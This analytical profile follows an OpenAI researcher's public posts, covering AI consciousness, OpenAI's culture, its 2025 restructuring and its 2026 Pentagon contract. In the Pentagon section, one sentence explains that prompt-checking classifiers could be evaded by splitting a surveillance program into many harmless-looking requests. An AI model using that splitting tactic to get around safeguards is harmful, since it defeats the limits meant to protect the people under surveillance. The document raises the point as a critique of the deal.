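On 3 August 2024, while still running his startup, McLaughlin posted that language models "are obviously conscious" and predicted he would get a lot of hate for it. The post got 1.15 million views. He said he had many thoughts on the subject, but SuperX preserves only the first post of the thread, so his arguments are missing.

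On 29 October 2025 he wrote that he thought less of the intelligence of anyone who believed in "qualia or the hard problem of consciousness". Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or the sting of a burn. The hard problem, named by the philosopher David Chalmers, is to explain why physical processes in the brain come with any feeling. In *Feeling, Causing and Explaining*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad regards it as a new name for the old mind–body problem.

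After five hours of angry replies, McLaughlin clarified that he specifically disliked people who find "pzombies experimentally indistinguishable from normal people". A philosophical zombie, or p-zombie, is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way but has no inner experience.

A serious argument supports his view. A zombie's brain would work exactly like ours, so the zombie would also insist that it had qualia, and for the same physical reasons. But then qualia would play no part in making people talk about qualia, which seems absurd. One can avoid this result by concluding that zombies are impossible or that qualia do not exist.

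Defenders of the hard problem can reply that zombies are indistinguishable from people by definition, and that nobody expects to meet one. The thought experiment is about whether a complete physical description of a person would leave anything out, and no experiment on behavior can settle that. Each of us also feels our own pain, which is evidence that an outside observer cannot collect. Dismissing this evidence because experiments cannot detect it assumes that only outside evidence counts, which is the point in dispute. If McLaughlin meant instead that an experiment could pick out the zombie, he would need to explain what feelings do that the same physical processes would not do without them.

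His two positions are consistent if by "conscious" he meant something a system can do, such as reason, keep track of its own state and describe it. A language model could then be conscious without qualia, and so could a person. A post from less than a week after the one on qualia suggests that he thinks this way. In it, he wrote that he had never thought about whether a language model had a "world model", an internal picture of how the world works, only about whether it did better on tests he found meaningful. But if in 2024 he meant that models have inner experience, he was attributing to them something he later mocked people for believing in. He may also have changed his mind in the 15 months between the posts.

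If he meant only what a system can do, his claim about language models is easier to defend but has less moral weight. *Might an LLM be conscious*, a post on LessWrong, describes current models as clearly sapient (capable of humanlike thought) but "not very obviously sentient" (able to feel). Many philosophers think feeling is what matters morally. A white paper summarized in Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) ties the ethical importance of consciousness to inner experience, because beings that have it may be able to suffer. McLaughlin seems to have some moral discomfort about how people treat machines. In March 2025 he wrote that he found "robot-pushing really disturbing", referring to demonstrations in which people shove humanoid robots to show how well they balance. He did not say whether he was worried about the robots or the people.

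The word "obviously" is hard to defend on either reading. Researchers have proposed hundreds of theories of consciousness and have no agreed way to test them against one another. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't dethrone consciousness* criticizes the opposite certainty, objecting to people who simply declare that language models understand nothing and therefore cannot be conscious. Asking a chatbot cannot settle the matter either. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* explains that models imitate text by humans, who nearly always describe themselves as conscious, while companies train or instruct their models to deny it. A model's answer therefore depends heavily on post-training, which is McLaughlin's field.

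## His posts on OpenAI's culture and his public dissent

McLaughlin mocked OpenAI in a post on 4 December 2024 for having "no leading model". He complained that o1 was too expensive and that GPT-4o "sucks", and he praised Anthropic's clean chat interface. He thought OpenAI wanted to kill OpenPipe with its own fine-tuning platform, Perplexity with a search product, and Cursor with an editing tool called Canvas, and he said it had failed to kill any of them. The post got about 540,000 views, according to SuperX.

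He was exaggerating for effect, since in his essay the month before he had named o1-preview his joint favorite model. He also had reason to resent OpenAI for copying its customers' products, because before he joined the company he was a founder building on its developer service.

### From critic to employee

His targets changed after he joined the company in January 2025. In February he asked on X whether Elon Musk could be trusted to "command the singularity". Musk had co-founded OpenAI, was suing it and ran a competitor, xAI, so the question suited McLaughlin's new employer. It also fit his argument in a TBPN interview that April that small differences in who holds money and political power during AI's development could lead to radically different futures. In November 2025 he belittled Anthropic too, in the remark about its reinforcement learning that he seems to have apologized for the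 next day.

He still criticized OpenAI on minor matters. TBPN Digest quotes him as saying in the same interview that OpenAI had "dug its own grave" with its model names and that the confusion was worse inside the company than outside. This was a safe complaint, because Altman had announced a plan to simplify the choice of models about a month earlier.

His view of startups changed less than his tone. In the interview he pointed to Manus, an AI agent that people loved even though OpenAI already sold two similar products, Deep Research and Operator. He used the survival of such startups to encourage developers, who are OpenAI's customers, whereas in December he had used it to mock the company.

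### "We are not a monoculture"

On 25 October 2025, McLaughlin argued with an X user called near about two unpopular decisions. OpenAI had launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, and Altman had announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. Near treated both as a leadership plan to raise revenue. McLaughlin replied that individual employees had pushed for them, and that "we are not a monoculture".

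Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, described a company where this could easily happen. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* summarizes the account he published in July 2025. When he asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one. A handful of people usually started a project without asking permission, and a team formed around it if it showed promise. French-Owen left before the Sora app came out, so he can't confirm who proposed it.

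TechCrunch's *OpenAI staff grapples with the company’s social media push* is also good evidence that the staff disagreed with one another. It covers several current and former researchers who expressed doubts on X about Sora. One of them, John Hallman, wrote that "AI-based feeds are scary", but praised the team's work on the app.

But near's complaint was about why OpenAI released these products, and McLaughlin's reply was about who had wanted to build them. An enthusiastic engineer can start a project that executives later approve because they expect it to make money. For example, three or four prototypes of Codex, the OpenAI coding assistant French-Owen worked on, were in circulation before the company decided to push for a launch. If executives let staff start whatever they like and then release whatever they expect to attract the most users, they are following a commercial strategy without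 ordering anyone to build anything.

Altman knew about the commercial appeal. In August 2025 he said on a podcast that adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT would "juice growth", according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*. He said OpenAI had resisted the temptation, but two months later he announced the erotica feature. The announcement came amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). Gizmodo put OpenAI's expected cash outflow at about $115 billion through 2029 and noted that Altman had been open about needing revenue. His stated reason for allowing erotica was the principle "treat adult users like adults". He may well have believed in it, but the company's need for revenue favored the same decision.

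OpenAI abandoned both products in March 2026, and the reasons support each side of the argument. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company shelved its adult mode after objections from staff, advisors and investors, which is evidence against a monoculture. But the leadership made the final decisions, in large part for business reasons. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told employees the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and productivity. Sora was unprofitable by then, but that doesn't refute near, since a company can release an app hoping for growth and not get it.

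McLaughlin may not have known why the executives approved either product. French-Owen wrote that OpenAI divided information among Slack workspaces with different permissions, and that he regularly read news in the press before anyone announced it internally. An employee in another part of the company could know which colleagues were keen on Sora without knowing how Altman weighed the decision.

On the same day as his exchange with near, McLaughlin said that he keeps his disagreements with OpenAI off X, which makes his defenses of the company easy to misread. If he agreed with ten out of twenty decisions and defended three of them on X, his readers would see three defenses and no criticism, just as they would if he agreed with all twenty. Each defense is still evidence that he supports that decision, if he follows his own rule, but readers can infer almost nothing from his silence about a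 decision.

### The new corporate structure

Three days later, on 28 October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business, which gave him something else to defend. A nonprofit had controlled the company since its founding and was entitled to all profits above a cap on what investors could earn. The restructuring removed the caps and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit remained in control and held equity worth about $130 billion.

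McLaughlin joked that OpenAI now had "the same greedy corporate structure" as Patagonia, Anthropic, Coursera and Change.org. When a user replied that the concern was the nonprofit's low share, McLaughlin answered that the share was worth only slightly less than all of Anthropic.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, quoted the exchange and disputed the comparison. A nonprofit owns all of Change.org's public benefit corporation. At Patagonia, a nonprofit holds 98 percent of the shares, and all profits go to charitable causes. OpenAI's nonprofit kept 26 percent. The comparison with Anthropic is stronger, since Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation and a trust helps govern it.

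A more damaging objection is that McLaughlin compared OpenAI with other companies when critics were comparing it with its own earlier promises. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the old caps would have limited investors to about $272 billion in total. If OpenAI had $1 trillion to distribute, the nonprofit would have received about $728 billion under the caps, whereas a 26 percent stake would give it $260 billion.

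If OpenAI has less than about $370 billion to distribute, the nonprofit would be better off with 26 percent, because investors would have taken most of the money before reaching their caps. Mowshowitz also thinks Levine's figure for the cap was too low, and a higher cap would reduce the nonprofit's loss. The nonprofit will get additional equity if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, but OpenAI did not say how much. Still, the caps were there in case OpenAI became enormously valuable, and the nonprofit gave up a great deal if it does.

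Mowshowitz argues that if OpenAI needed to drop the caps to raise money, that might justify uncapped shares for new investors, but not a gift to people who had already invested under the old terms.

He was much happier with the rules on control. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model without considering the cost to shareholders. McLaughlin could have made a stronger case with these powers than with the list of companies.

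### The Pentagon deal

Four months later he broke his usual silence about disagreements. The dispute began with Anthropic, whose Pentagon contract prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* describes the events. On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop both limits by 5:01 p.m. that Friday. On Wednesday a Pentagon official called Altman, and within a day they had drafted the outline of a separate deal.

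Altman said publicly that week that he shared Anthropic's limits. In an open letter, 96 OpenAI employees asked their leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Leadership Defends Deal With Pentagon as Employees Wait in Limbo*. French-Owen had put the workforce at more than 3,000 in 2025, so the signers were about 3 percent of it, or less if the company had grown since.

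On Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that could keep other military contractors from working with it. A few hours later, Altman announced that the Pentagon would use OpenAI's models in classified systems.

He said the deal kept the two limits that Anthropic had wanted. The published extracts were weaker: they allowed use "for all lawful purposes" and barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as defined by existing law. Understanding AI pointed out that the laws OpenAI cited had not stopped the government from collecting millions of Americans' phone records before 2013. The clause on autonomous weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, and the Pentagon can change its own policy.

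Altman defended the deal on X on Saturday night. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that he admitted the deal was "definitely rushed" but said he had wanted to calm the conflict between the military and the AI industry. He also argued that elected governments, not AI companies, should decide how the technology is used. Other executives said that OpenAI would rely on both the contract and technical safeguards, including classifiers, which check prompts and refuse those that cross the company's limits. But a classifier checks one request at a time, and the government could split a surveillance program into thousands of requests that each look harmless.

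On the morning of Monday 2 March, McLaughlin posted, "i personally don't think this deal was worth it". The post received nearly 500,000 views, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), about as many as his attack on OpenAI in December 2024. His mild wording implies that the deal had benefits as well as costs, and leaves open whether he objected to the contract's terms, the treatment of Anthropic or the damage to OpenAI's reputation. His colleague Leo Gao, who works on alignment, had been more specific, calling the contract's restrictions "window dressing".

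McLaughlin then posted about the discussion inside the company, which he called "overwhelming". He added that he was "incredibly proud to work somewhere where people can speak their mind". Gizmodo quoted only the first remark, so its readers didn't see that he had also praised the company. Gold's CNN report, *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*, included both.

His colleagues' behavior partly supports his praise. Gao had criticized the deal under his own name, and Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, publicly asked for independent lawyers to examine the revised contract. But another current employee spoke to CNN only anonymously. This suggests that some employees felt less free to speak than McLaughlin did, though it is weak evidence of fear because many companies restrict what staff may tell reporters.

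### Whether his post changed the contract

Altman announced changes that same evening. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026) carries a time stamp of 2:58 a.m. UTC on 3 March, just before 7 p.m. on Monday in San Francisco. He wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The main changes were these:

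- The Pentagon could not intentionally use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.
- The restrictions now covered data bought from companies, such as phone locations and records from fitness apps.
- Defense intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract.

Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the new surveillance language a significant improvement but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons.

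McLaughlin objected in the morning and the contract changed by night, but the timing alone doesn't prove that he influenced it. French-Owen's account makes some influence plausible. He wrote that if a post about OpenAI goes viral, someone at the company will probably read and consider it, and he repeated a friend's joke that "this company runs on twitter vibes". McLaughlin's announcement of the fix for GPT-4o's flattery also shows how closely staff followed complaints on X.

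But Altman had conceded on Saturday, two days before McLaughlin's post, that the deal was rushed, and many others were pressing him. Hundreds of thousands of people saw the post, while enough customers were switching to Claude to put it at the top of Apple's App Store. Protesters had chalked "Where are your redlines?" outside OpenAI's offices.

The content of the changes also suggests that OpenAI was responding to other critics. On Saturday, users had asked what would happen if the military bought Americans' data from companies. Katrina Mulligan, who ran OpenAI's national security partnerships, answered that OpenAI could not prevent such purchases. By Monday the contract restricted the use of OpenAI's models on that data. McLaughlin had proposed no such clause in his one-sentence verdict. His post may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI would probably have made the same changes without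 it.

At a staff meeting on Tuesday, Altman repeated that rushing the announcement had been a mistake. He told employees that OpenAI could not judge individual uses of its technology, and he did not offer them a say in particular military operations.

### After the dispute

McLaughlin seems to have kept his job, since his personal page still described his work at OpenAI three months after the post. No known report describes any punishment. This is consistent with his claim that people there can speak their minds, though a company can penalize an employee in ways outsiders never see, such as a smaller bonus or a less interesting project.

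Staff kept challenging the leadership that year. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe a dispute involving Greg Brockman that began around a company blog post on AI policy in June. If employees could get Brockman to back down through Slack, the "overwhelming" internal discussion in March may have mattered more to Altman than anything McLaughlin wrote in public.

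McLaughlin stayed at OpenAI, and his best-known criticism of the company as an employee is nine words long. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, chose to leave and then argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Robinson gave up his position and his access to the company's work, but he could make his case at length without also posting in his employer's defense.
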